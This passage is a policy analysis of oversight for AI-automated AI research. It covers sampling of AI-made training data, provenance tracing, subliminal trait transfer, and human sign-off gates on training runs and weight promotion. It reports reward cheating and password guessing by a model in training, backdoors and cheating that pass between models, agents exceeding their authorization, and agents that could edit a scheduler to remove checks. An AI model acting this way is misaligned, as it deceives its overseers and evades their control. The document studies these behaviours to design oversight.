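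The size of the batch hardly affects this bound, so sampling works well for large batches. This is also sampling's main weakness, since a defect rate of 0.1% in a billion items means a million defective items. To bound the rate at one in a million, a person would have to read three million items without finding a defect, which would take 25 working years. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognizes every defect. If the reviewer misses half of them, the bound from 3,000 items doubles to 0.2%.

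Some real defects are rare enough for a random sample to miss. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 examine samples of training episodes from every step of Mythos 5.1's reinforcement learning. In a large group of coding environments, Mythos 5.1 was rewarded for cheating in about 0.06% of episodes. At that rate, a random sample of 3,000 episodes would contain no rewarded cheating about one time in six. Long coding episodes also take far more than a minute to read. At half an hour each, one person would need nine months of full-time work to read 3,000 of them.

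When a filter selects outputs, the selection depends on what the filter checks. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) describes an experiment in which a system generated, repaired and verified environments until it had accepted 100 of the roughly 200 it built. Nobody needed to look at any of them. This is fairly safe if people wrote a sound check, but in IQuest-Q1 agents wrote some of the tests. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that when a model writes code and tests together, the tests can share the code's errors. A person who approves such a filter approves a procedure without knowing which outputs it will accept.

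A person who approves the recipe knows even less about the data. They know which model will generate mathematics problems and which program will check them, but they may never see any of the problems.

### What the strict and loose readings would do

On the strict reading, a person must select each AI output that enters a successor's training, by whatever route. This would prohibit standard practice at practically every large developer. It might even prohibit reinforcement learning on tasks that people wrote, because each version of the model learns from the previous version's attempts. A drafter could avoid the last result by defining a successor as a separately released or deployed model, but the strict reading would still prohibit most AI grading, most AI filtering and nearly all bulk synthetic text.

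One argument for the strict reading is that it could slow AI progress by cutting off the supply of AI-made training data. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) of Google DeepMind count AI that creates or curates better data for next-generation models as a form of recursive improvement, and think it is plausibly happening already. They also suggest that training on a model's own interactions may overcome a shortage of good data. But a cap on computing power would slow progress more directly, and an inspector could check it without deciding whether an AI had written a web page. The strict reading would also rule out the AI grading that Pachocki describes as a core part of making today's assistants. He calls the method brittle, but it isn't obvious that a model trained without it would be safer.

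On the loose reading, a person only has to approve the recipe. The nightly mathematics job described at the start would pass because a person designed the procedure. The task generator in Intern-S2-Preview would also pass if the approved plan allowed it to adjust itself. Almost the only work that would clearly fail is a system like A-Evolve-Training, which rewrites the recipe, and a laboratory could probably make even that comply by approving a recipe for changing recipes. This version of the test would therefore add some paperwork but have almost no other effect.

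The two middle depths don't solve the problem by themselves. Requiring human approval of the filter would permit most current practice, since someone at the laboratory presumably approved the filter already. Requiring human review of a sample would change more. Laboratories already sample their training episodes, but an AI reads most of the samples. Anthropic's experts read hundreds of transcripts by hand for the entire alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1, and not all of those came from training. Even if 300 of them had been a random sample of training episodes and none had shown a defect, the upper bound on the defect rate would still have been 1%.

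### Narrower versions

A narrower test could count only outputs that an AI chose both to produce and to admit to its successor's training data. This would exempt DeepSeek's filter, which admitted pages but didn't write them, and a model that answers fixed problems for a checking program that people wrote. The test would target systems in which an AI decides what its successor is trained on.

Autodata is a good example for this test because Kulikov and colleagues built two versions of nearly the same system. In the first, an AI agent read computer science papers and had a model write questions about them. A small model and a much larger one then tried to answer, and an AI judge scored them. The system accepted a question only if the large model averaged at least 0.65, the small one scored below 0.5, and the gap between them was at least 20 percentage points. It took an average of 6.59 rounds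 to get an acceptable question. In the second version, for legal questions, an AI judge used the pattern of answers, rather than fixed thresholds, to decide whether to accept each question.

Read literally, the narrower test would permit the first system, where people had set the thresholds, and prohibit the second. This is a strange place to draw a legal line, because an AI wrote the questions, marking schemes and scores in both systems. The researchers also had a good reason to drop the thresholds for legal questions. The initial questions were so hard that the small model often scored zero and had little to learn from, yet most of them would have passed the old thresholds. A prohibition would therefore have pushed the researchers towards the worse filter. A laboratory could also easily evade it by asking the legal judge for a score out of ten and having a person set the pass mark at seven.

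The drafter can close this loophole by specifying that AI admits the data whenever a threshold on an AI's score decides what gets in. Both systems would then fail the test, which seems right if the rule is meant to prevent inherited flaws. After training on the computer science questions, the small model's score on a held-out set of them rose from 0.366 to 0.632, compared with 0.500 after training on questions from a simpler AI method. But the same AI, Kimi-K2.6, wrote the questions, supplied the training rewards and graded the final test. Some of the gain may come from learning to produce answers that Kimi scores highly, and a person might be able to detect this by reading a few dozen answers.

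Another way to narrow the test, which addresses recursion directly, is to count only outputs from a developer's own line of models, where the new model or its descendants will supply more training material. Kulikov and colleagues used Kimi to train a small Qwen model from a different developer, and their experiment did not use the Qwen model to improve Kimi. This is ordinary training of a weaker model with a stronger one and does not close the loop. IQuest-Q1 would fail the test because its developers used their own model to build its training environments.

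The table compares the two narrower versions, with the loophole in the first one closed.

| Example | AI chooses what to produce and admits it | Output comes from the developer's own line of models |
|---|---|---|
| Page filter in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | Permitted | Permitted |
| Nightly mathematics job | Permitted | Prohibited |
| Exam questions by Kulikov and colleagues | Prohibited | Permitted |
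| Environments in *IQuest-Q1* | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| AI grading against a constitution | Permitted if people wrote the tasks | Prohibited if the developer's own model is the grader |

The versions disagree about most of the examples because they address different harms. The first does not cover the nightly job, which is a closed loop. A sound checking program limits the damage in that job, but Chen and colleagues point out that keeping every correct final answer also keeps lucky guesses with bad reasoning. The second version does not cover flaws that come from somebody else's model, and two companies could evade it by exchanging training data. A drafter concerned about both harms could prohibit whatever fails either version, but that would again prohibit much of the AI grading in safety training.

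It may work better to use the narrower versions of the test to decide what people must review, and to prohibit only what nobody has reviewed. A laboratory could then use output that fails either version if a person had reviewed every environment and a random sample of each batch of other material. The rule would set the largest acceptable defect rate, which would determine the sample size. Unreadable material, such as the probabilities in self-distillation, would need a different safeguard, perhaps approval of the whole training run. The inspector would also need records of which material came from AI, and keeping them is a separate problem.

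An incident at Anthropic gives some idea of how well such a review might work. Early in Mythos 5.1's reinforcement learning, staff noticed during a manual review that some environments rewarded destructive actions. For example, a small fraction of tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, which encouraged it to guess common ones such as "admin123". In later tests on other environments with login screens, Mythos 5.1 tried to guess the credentials every time. Other Claude models did the same, so this training run can't be the only cause. Anthropic then audited every environment of this type and found that around half either rewarded such hacks or made them possible.

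Half the environments were flawed, so even a random sample of ten would have had a 99.9% chance of including at least one bad one. Anthropic had tested environments before using them, but with older models that couldn't find some of the hacks, and it hadn't rechecked old environments after improving its tests. A human reviewer reading only the task descriptions might have missed the hacks too. People found them by looking at what the new model did during training, so a sampling rule should require fresh samples throughout the run, of both the model's attempts and the material it started from.

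## Tracing AI outputs into training data

A rule that requires people to review AI outputs before they are used for training can work only if an inspector can tell which items came from AI. The best evidence is a record the laboratory makes when a model produces an item. If the records are missing or doubtful, the inspector can check whether the laboratory really trained the model on the dataset it declared. Failing that, the inspector can look for traces of AI output in the finished model or in the text. This requires less help from the laboratory but gives weaker evidence.

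### Records made at the source

A provenance record shows where a piece of training data or code came from and what happened to it afterwards. For an exercise written by AI, a useful record would contain:

- a cryptographic hash of the exercise, which is a short code computed from the text that changes completely if anyone alters a single character
- the model and version that wrote it, and a hash of the prompt
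- every later edit or filter, with the person or program responsible
- the name of whoever selected it, and the date
- a digital signature from the system that ran the model

A dataset manifest lists the hash of every item in a dataset. If the training program logs which manifest it loaded, an inspector can trace a model to its manifest, then to a single item, and then to the prompt that produced the item. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that does part of this. The prototype runs the training job itself, records hashes of the dataset and the model, and signs the result, so a verifier can detect later tampering. It handles only small models for tabular and image data, and its records start with the finished dataset, so they do not cover the prompts used to produce it.

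A hash proves that a file hasn't changed since it was hashed, but not that the file's label is true. If a researcher pastes AI text into a file and registers it as human work, the hash will still match. So the signature should come from the system that runs the model, and that system should log everything the model writes. An inspector could then search the logs for items from a supposedly human-written dataset. A long exact match would be close to conclusive, but finding no match would prove little, because moving one comma changes the hash.

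Version-control systems such as Git record who made each change to code and when, and some coding agents add a line to this record naming the model as co-author. Anyone can delete that line, so its absence isn't evidence of human work. The agents' session logs are better evidence because they contain the edits. At a laboratory where AI writes nearly all the code, it would be simpler to presume that AI wrote everything and ask people to mark the parts they wrote.

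### Proving that a dataset produced a model

A laboratory with perfect records for one dataset could still train on a second one that it never declared. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way for an outside verifier to check this. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer hashes every item, joins the hashes to a random number and hashes the result. This gives a seed that fixes both the model's starting weights and the order of the training data.
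2. The developer trains the model in that order and saves its weights at regular intervals. The saved versions are called checkpoints.
3. The developer gives the verifier the data, the code, the settings and the checkpoints.
4. The verifier recomputes the seed. Changing one item would have produced a completely different order, so the developer can't feasibly invent a substitute dataset afterwards that fits the checkpoints.
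5. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint shows signs of recent training on the data that supposedly came just before it.
6. The verifier looks for unusually large jumps between checkpoints, repeats the training for those segments and a few random ones, and compares the resulting weights with the reported ones.

The fifth step works because a model fits its most recent training data slightly too well. Choi and colleagues define the memorization of an item *d* by a model with weights *W* as

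M(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-out data − loss on *d*,

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. Memorization usually peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trains on *d* and then fades. The verifier takes some items from the declared segment and counts how many rose in memorization by more than the median for the whole training set. If the declared order were false, about half of them would. If 70 out of 100 did, the order would almost certainly be genuine, since chance alone would produce such a result about once in 25,000 tries.

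These tests take about 1.3% of the computing used for the original run, plus whatever the verifier uses to repeat segments. The verifier computes losses for four samples, each the size of 1% of the data, and computing a loss takes about a third as much work as training on the item (4 × 1% × 1/3 ≈ 1.3%).

In experiments on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the method detected invented checkpoints and a transcript that switched from one training run to another. It is weaker against undeclared extra data, which is what a laboratory hiding AI outputs would use. The memorization test can't detect such data because the verifier doesn't have the items to test. Repeating a segment revealed when 5% of a different kind of text had been added, but a developer who added a modest amount in a few segments would probably escape detection. Choi and colleagues also say that the method doesn't apply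 to reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist until the model produces it. Much of the AI grading that the training-input test is meant to cover happens in reinforcement learning.

Later methods close some of these gaps. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) adds a program to the training run that writes a signed log entry for every update to the weights. Each entry contains fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after, and is linked to the previous entry by a hash. The program also replays a random 1% of the updates, so tampering with one update would escape the replay 99% of the time, but tampering with 300 would escape only about 5% of the time (0.99<sup>300</sup>). A verifier can check whether the developer used a particular item, and the method reliably detects added data, which the 2023 method did not. On a model with two billion weights, it slowed training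 by at most 19%. Because the program logs data as the model uses it, the approach might extend to reinforcement learning, though Liu and Sharma didn't test that. They also make the strong assumption that a developer with a motive to cheat can't alter or imitate a scrambled program running on its own machines.

Replaying is also difficult because different chips round numbers differently. Even an honest replay produces weights slightly different from the reported ones, and a small manipulation could go unnoticed within that difference. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) removed the difference by fixing the order of every calculation, so anyone can replay any step of the model's training on an ordinary computer and get a bit-for-bit identical result. Training this way cost about five times as much as usual, which few frontier developers would accept for a whole run, though it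 may be bearable for short stages. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a check on the fine-tuning of a model with seven billion weights. The verifier drew ten steps at random, replayed seven successfully and stopped at the eighth, in just over six minutes.

Laboratories will object to showing anyone their data and weights. One solution is to do the replaying in a data centre that both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes this, along with chips that occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and estimates that the chips would take one to five years to develop. Another solution is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a developer prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. A drafter should check which statement the proof covers, because *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that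 every update used the committed data from proofs that need much less computation but certify only some property of the training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) offers a proof of the second kind, which certifies how well the finished model does on an auditor's test. This would not help here, because models trained on different data can reach the same score.

Even a perfect proof of this kind establishes only which items the model was trained on. If the developer labelled a million AI-written essays as human work, the proof would confirm that the model was trained on those essays but would not show who wrote them.

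### Watermark traces in a finished model

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in AI-written text. In one common scheme, before the model chooses each token, a program uses a secret key and the previous two tokens to mark a quarter of the vocabulary as "green", then makes the green tokens more likely. Anyone with the key can detect the pattern by counting green tokens. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) found that a model trained on watermarked text picks up a faint preference for green tokens.

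To test a suspect model, the tester feeds it watermarked text, records which token it predicts next at *N* places, and counts the green predictions. A model that never trained on watermarked text would predict a green token a quarter of the time, so its count would follow a binomial distribution with *N* trials. In the experiments, *N* was 225,000, so the expected count was 56,250, with a standard deviation of about 205. A count of 57,130 is only 25.4% green, but a model that never trained on watermarked text would reach it only about once in 100,000 tests (a p-value of 10<sup>−5</sup>). The tester has to skip repeated combinations of tokens and any already in the prompt. Without that precaution, these models failed the test overwhelmingly in one setting.

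Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on 100,000 instructions and answers, some of them from a watermarked Llama model. With access to the trained model's probabilities but not the training texts, they could detect the watermark at a p-value below 10<sup>−5</sup> when 5% of the data carried it. When they could only read the model's answers, they needed about 10%. If they had the training texts, 1% was enough with either kind of access to the model. Further training on human text raised the p-value from about 10<sup>−15</sup> to 10<sup>−8</sup>, which is still strong evidence.

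In a dispute, a p-value that low would be strong evidence that the model had trained on outputs from the watermarked model or on text copied from them. It wouldn't identify the training items involved or show whether a person had selected them. A negative result would mean even less, because a laboratory can switch off the watermark for internal work unless the rule forbids it. Watermarking also can't trace grades or filtering decisions, because they contain no text to watermark.

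### Tests of model descent

Without a watermark to check, an inspector can compare models' predictions. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) had several candidate "teacher" models answer the same questions. They then measured how much better the suspect model predicted each teacher's answers than an earlier version of the suspect did. When the true teacher was among the candidates, the method identified it for all 19 models the researchers had trained and for seven public models known to have learned from DeepSeek-R1.

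Deciding whether any model on the list was a teacher was harder. After calibration on other students of the same teachers, the test detected 13 of the 19 cases and named no model when the true teacher was removed from the list. For teachers not represented in the calibration data, it named a wrong model in 5 of 19 cases. The method also needed the teachers' reasoning. With only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, it failed to identify DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of any of the public models.

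This test is poor at showing that a laboratory trained a model on its own earlier model's outputs. The earlier version used for comparison should ideally not have learned from the teacher, and a laboratory that trains every model on its predecessors' outputs may not have such a version. Models from the same family resemble each other anyway, which is why Rawat and colleagues left close relatives off their lists. The test is better suited to catching two companies that exchange training data to evade a rule about their own models.

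In *Poster*, Chen and Du (2026) train one group of models on the suspected teacher's reasoning and another group without it, then check which group the suspected student resembles. The test caught every case at a significance level of 2%, but they tried it with only one teacher.

Other tests check whether a model's weights started out as another model's, which can be true even if neither model trained on the other's text. According to *Witness Overlap* (2026), a test using only the models' outputs found 146 of 160 true descendants and wrongly flagged one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the same fading memorization as Choi and colleagues. If a suspect model's text reflects the random order in which another model saw its training data, the two are very unlikely to be independent. Neither result shows that AI outputs entered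 training, but a shared starting point strongly affects what those outputs can pass on.

### AI-text detectors

Detectors examine the dataset instead of the model, and the best are now very good at recognizing text written entirely by AI. *MELD* (2026) compares detectors on AI texts, including some that people had altered to avoid detection, with each detector set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts. MELD's own detector caught 99.2% of the AI texts, the commercial detector GPTZero caught 92.9%, and GLTR, an older tool, caught 36.5%.

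If an inspector ran GPTZero with a 1% false-positive rate on a million documents, 50,000 of them written by AI, it would correctly flag about 46,500 but also flag 9,500 human documents, so about one flag in six would be wrong. That is good enough to show that a dataset contains a lot of AI text, but not to prove that AI wrote a particular document. General-purpose models may do better. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reports false-positive rates near zero, at a cost of $27 per 1,000 documents with OpenAI's Sol. Checking a billion documents would cost $27 million at that rate, so an inspector would have to check a sample.

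Inspectors shouldn't rely on the error rates that vendors advertise. They can measure false positives themselves by running the detector on text from before AI writing was common, as *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) does with web pages from before 2022 and *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) does with essays submitted before ChatGPT. The essay study found very few false positives when only "AI" labels counted, but GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" labels also counted and the required confidence was lower. Missed AI text is harder to measure because nobody knows which later applicants used AI.

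### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that even data that looks harmless, such as lists of numbers, is worth tracing. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a fresh copy of the same original model on the rest. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that this copy named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Broad misalignment also passed from one model to another through numbers, even after Cloud and colleagues had removed numbers with negative associations.

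Gisler and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary sentences. A model that preferred dolphins paraphrased statements that had nothing to do with animals, and automatic checks removed any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Training a model on the remaining paraphrases raised its preference for dolphins by 19 points. When the original statements were insults about dolphins, the preference still rose by 18 points. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested.

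An AI judge's scores can also pass a trait to the model being trained. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained a model only on its own answers. An AI judge with a hidden preference scored each answer, and the model picked up that preference. They detected no transfer when the judge was built on a different model.

The main condition for subliminal learning seems to be a shared base model, meaning that both models started from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues found that the effect required one. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animal preferences and found no transfer in either direction between the OLMo and Qwen models. But Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found weak transfer between different base models, so a drafter shouldn't treat the condition as absolute.

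The strength of the effect also depends on the training method. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a model with a preference for cats, a student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time if all its weights could change, and 87% of the time if training was limited to a very small adjustment. The low rate when all weights can change is only mildly reassuring about large laboratories, because Feng and colleagues also found that more data strengthens the effect. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor (a hidden trigger for some behaviour) and a tendency to cheat on agent tasks can pass between models in the same way, though the result is sensitive to the exact set-up.

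These findings weaken one of the main arguments for the training-input test, which is that human selection stops flaws from passing to the next model. A person could read every number sequence and have no reason to reject any of them, so knowing which model wrote the data is more useful than reading it. This favours the version of the test that covers outputs from a developer's own line of models, since they are the most likely to share a base model.

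An inspector could also examine the new model. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) translated the changes in a student's weights into words and could name the hidden trait of nearly every student without access to its training data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that identified and blocked the transfer in the tasks it covers. Both methods are promising, but most of the traits were things like a favourite animal or colour. A tendency to sabotage safety research may not show up as a single word.

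### What breaks a record

Human rewriting removes or weakens most of the evidence in the text. If a researcher rewords an AI-written exercise, the hash no longer matches, the watermark weakens and a detector may classify the result as human, even though the problem and its solution came from the AI. The editing history would show the exercise's origin if the laboratory's software had kept it. It is unclear whether a human rewrite also removes subliminal traits, because the AI did the rewriting in the paraphrase experiments.

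Better detection can't settle when a text written partly by a human and partly by an AI should count as AI output. The commercial detector Pangram labels a text "AI-assisted" only after a certain amount of AI editing, while the benchmarks in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* define edited text differently. A rule that sets a percentage will produce disputes about how to calculate it. It would be simpler to count an item as AI output if any AI-written passage remains in it.

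Sometimes an AI influences training data only by suggesting an idea. An agent might suggest that the next model needs more long proofs, and a researcher might then collect a thousand proofs by human mathematicians. No test of the data or the model could detect the agent's influence, so such cases should probably fall under the experiment-choice test rather than the training-input test.

Bought data is a more practical problem, because the laboratory's records begin when the file arrives. Sander and colleagues mention crowd workers who used ChatGPT to do their tasks, so a buyer can pay for human answers and get AI ones. A contract can require the seller to supply provenance records, but the seller may not know what its workers did. Running a detector on a sample of each delivery would reveal widespread use of AI. A detector could also help identify which models were used. *MELD* assigns texts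 to one of seven model families with 92% accuracy, though that isn't accurate enough to accuse anyone over a single document.

A match in a laboratory's logs or a strong watermark result can prove that AI output entered a training set, but proving that none did is nearly impossible. If the inspector has to prove that material came from AI, a laboratory benefits from keeping poor records. A drafter could reverse this incentive by treating every item without a provenance record as AI output that needs human review, except text that an independent archive had stored before 2022.

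## Requiring human sign-off on training runs and new weights

Reviewing training data will always miss some flaws, so a drafter will probably also want points where work stops until a named person approves the next step. These sign-off gates can support either test. A gate before a scaled-up experiment keeps a person involved in setting the direction of the research, and a gate before a training run gives someone a last chance to ask what is in the data.

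### Decisions to reserve for people

Pistillo and colleagues report that humans still control consequential decisions at the leading companies. They base this partly on version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in July 2026. But current practice doesn't commit the companies to continuing it, and Pistillo and colleagues find it unclear which decisions any company would reserve for humans no matter how capable its agents became. In a November 2026 stock-market filing, Anthropic said it was considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents take on more of its research, but it had not yet said which decisions.

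Besides the examples given at the start, Pistillo and colleagues list other candidates for sign-off, including continuing development from a saved version of a model, pausing work because of a risk assessment, and retiring or replacing models. Requiring sign-off for all of these would be a mistake. If a monitor detects a dangerous run, waiting for permission to stop it adds to the danger. A better rule would let any employee or automatic monitor stop work without approval, but require approval to restart it. Stopping a monitor would also require approval, because that loosens oversight.

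A drafter could reasonably begin by requiring human sign-off to start a large training run, scale up an experiment, promote new weights or make any change that loosens oversight of agents. The last is easy to overlook because it uses no computing power and may only require changing one line in a settings file. Epoch AI's catalogue of research tasks includes deciding what to ship to the main model but not deciding whether to relax the monitoring of agents. Companies also use AI classifiers to block risky actions by agents, and Pistillo and colleagues note that users can choose which categories to block and which exceptions to allow. Requiring sign-off would prevent an agent or a single researcher from adding an exception alone.

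Clymer and colleagues wrote their paper on bare minimum mitigations after a two-day workshop with 20 participants. They start from the Beijing statement's demand for explicit human approval, and admit that "the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear". Instead of supplying those criteria, they propose four safeguards:

- Developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even when agents do the work.
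- They should be able to detect agents that badly misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorized training runs.
- They should quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that arise from AI-accelerated research.
- They should protect critical software, such as model weights, from theft by people or by AI systems.

Developers would need the first two safeguards by the time agents automate most internal research. Clymer and colleagues define this as the point at which a laboratory would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. Some laboratories may already have passed it. Developers would need the other two safeguards before agents could improve to catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with little computing power and help from only a handful of people. Clymer and colleagues describe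 their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", so a drafter can't copy them directly into a law.

Still, the safeguards help in designing gates. A laboratory can recognize an unauthorized training run only if it has a procedure for authorizing runs. Although nobody has settled what makes approval meaningful, a rule can at least require that signers see the evidence, have time to read it and are free to refuse. Checking whether they then use their own judgment is harder and requires testing them.

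### Why weight promotion matters most

If a laboratory could require human sign-off at only one step, it should probably be weight promotion. A successor may be a much better researcher than the model before it, but the old model still does the research as long as the successor's weights stay in storage. Agents can run any number of experiments and train any number of models, but the loop closes only when one of those models starts work on the next.

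An agent that promotes new weights without permission can do more harm than one that scales up an experiment without permission, because a model that nobody has approved may then start choosing experiments, writing training code and grading its own successor. The unauthorized experiment takes some of the laboratory's chip time and produces a model that nobody is using.

A promotion gate also works regardless of how the improvement came about. People have to make the same decision after a huge training run as after a small one that uses a clever new method. Promotions should be much rarer than experiments, so people can spend days on each promotion.

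Promotion needs a careful definition. In the nightly mathematics job described at the start, every new version that replaces the old one is a promotion, so someone would have to sign each morning or approve a fixed number of rounds in advance, which seems right. But in ordinary reinforcement learning, every weight update would also count as a promotion, and one run may contain thousands. The rule could exempt weights that only produce material for their own approved training run. The approval should expire after a set number of days or operations, so that a laboratory can't avoid further sign-off by calling the nightly job one endless run.

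Testing could become another loophole. People need test results before they can approve a model, and the most realistic test of an AI researcher is real research. A team could keep "testing" a new model for months while using everything it produced. The rule should keep the code, data and findings the model produces out of other work until someone approves its promotion. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, already treats research and internal deployment as separate stages. The company confines models to sandboxes in the research stage, then tests their alignment and monitors them closely in internal deployment. The sign-off would fit between the two stages, though the signers would need some of the alignment results before internal deployment began.

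This gate does not cover improvements made without new weights. Better tools, a longer memory or more computing power for reasoning can all make the same model a better researcher. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that advances in reasoning sometimes let it improve models "without major new training runs". A drafter could extend the gate to any change in an agent's software that raises the agent's score on research tests by more than a set margin, but laboratories would then have to run those tests often, and someone would have to keep them up to date.

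A more serious problem is that the signers may be unable to tell a good model from a bad one. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. The signers should therefore also review the record of how the laboratory made the model. The earlier gates are worth keeping because they produce that record.

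### Who signs and what they must see

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal safety leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The safety leaders can advise against a deployment but can't block it, and the people who can block it are also responsible for keeping up with competitors. A law could instead require two signatures, one from the head of the research project and one from a safety lead who doesn't report to that person, so that either could stop the work by refusing to sign.

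Other fields have long required two people for dangerous or costly actions. The American military's two-person rule for nuclear weapons requires at least two authorized people to be present, each able to detect an incorrect or unauthorized procedure. In missile launch centres, two officers must turn their keys together, at switches too far apart for one person to reach both. Requiring both people to understand the procedure would be useful in a laboratory, because it would rule out a second signer who can't understand a training plan. But launch officers check only whether an order is authentic, while someone approving a training run has to judge whether it is a good idea. Two people who have read the same AI-written summary may well make the same mistake in that judgment.

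Banks similarly require one employee to enter a large payment and another to release it. In 2016, thieves stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank after obtaining login details that let them both create and approve transfers. Two approvals give little protection if an intruder on the same network can supply both. This is a concern for a laboratory because AI agents have at times exceeded what people had authorized. Each signer should therefore approve with a physical security key that only a person can operate.

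A third signer could come from outside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which four organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) independently evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring. The pilot's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, and a law would need to cover both for outside signers. But assessors who approve a model's promotion become partly responsible for it, and may be slower to report later problems with the model. It may be better to leave approval to the company and give assessors the same evidence as the signers and the power to delay a promotion.

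The table sets out one possible arrangement.

| Gate | When it applies | Who signs | What they must see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training run | Before the run, and again after each set amount of computing | Research lead and safety lead | Purpose, starting weights, data manifest, computing requested |
| Scaling up an experiment | When the next version would use at least ten times as much computing | Research lead | Small-scale results, including failed runs, and the alternatives |
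| Weight promotion | Before new weights do any work outside their own training run and tests | Research lead and safety lead | Test results, known flaws, AI outputs used in training, planned permissions |
| Loosening oversight | Before anyone removes a monitor, adds an exception or widens an agent's permissions | Safety lead and security lead | The exact change, who or what proposed it, and when it expires |

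Scaling up an experiment needs only one signature because it happens often and is easy to reverse. If the larger experiment counts as a large training run, it needs both signatures.

The evidence for a long run has to be kept current, because a model can change a great deal during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk of the kind other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

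Clymer and colleagues add that developers should not rely on AI to assess safety evidence unless they have compelling reasons to trust it. An agent could still draft the summary, but the signers would need the underlying results and the authority to order another test. They should also know which results the summary left out. If a laboratory ran 40 alignment tests and the file contains only the 30 that went well, it will mislead the signers even if every statement in it is true.

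### Deadlines and enforcement

If nobody answers a request for approval, the work should wait. A minimum reading time, perhaps two working days for a promotion, makes more sense than a deadline for the signers, which would encourage hasty approvals. The laboratory should be free to go back to the last approved weights without a new signature, so that a faulty model doesn't stay in place during those two days.

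Stopping dangerous work requires a short deadline. OpenAI halts a flagged process if its teams can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was a false positive, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident that shows the value of such a rule. OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. An automatic halt 30 minutes after the flag would have ended it about two hours sooner.

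The computing cluster can enforce approvals through its scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips. A request for a training run would contain hashes of the code, the data manifest and the starting weights, along with a compute limit and an expiry date. The signers would sign the whole package with their keys, and the scheduler would refuse any job that didn't match it, even if an agent had changed only one line of the training code after the approval. Long runs often crash and need small repairs, so the approval should list the changes engineers may make without new signatures, such as replacing a broken chip or restarting from the last checkpoint.

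Promotion needs a similar control on the machines that run finished models. These machines would load only weights whose hash is on an approved list, and the laboratory would keep all other weights encrypted. Much of this is ordinary security practice. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI advises encrypting unreleased weights and requiring several people to approve sensitive actions.

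Agents may also maintain the scheduler, and an agent that can edit the scheduler can remove the check. Clymer and colleagues say oversight and security measures must withstand subversion by a company's own agents unless strong evidence shows the agents are trustworthy. They also worry that an agent could compromise a server so subtly that the developer no longer knew what code was running on it. The program that checks signatures should therefore run on a separate system that no agent can change, and any human change to it should go through the gate for loosening oversight.

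The cluster also needs a way to stop jobs that are already running. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection and automatically halts the work if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. The company can also stop the output of models in research jobs within 35 seconds of an order. Stopping a job is therefore quick once someone orders it, and most of the delay in the incident above came from people.

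### How large a run must be

A rule requiring human sign-off on large training runs needs a compute threshold. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An Nvidia H100 chip running at about 40% of its top speed performs roughly 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations an hour, so a run of that size takes about 70 million chip-hours, or two months on 50,000 chips.

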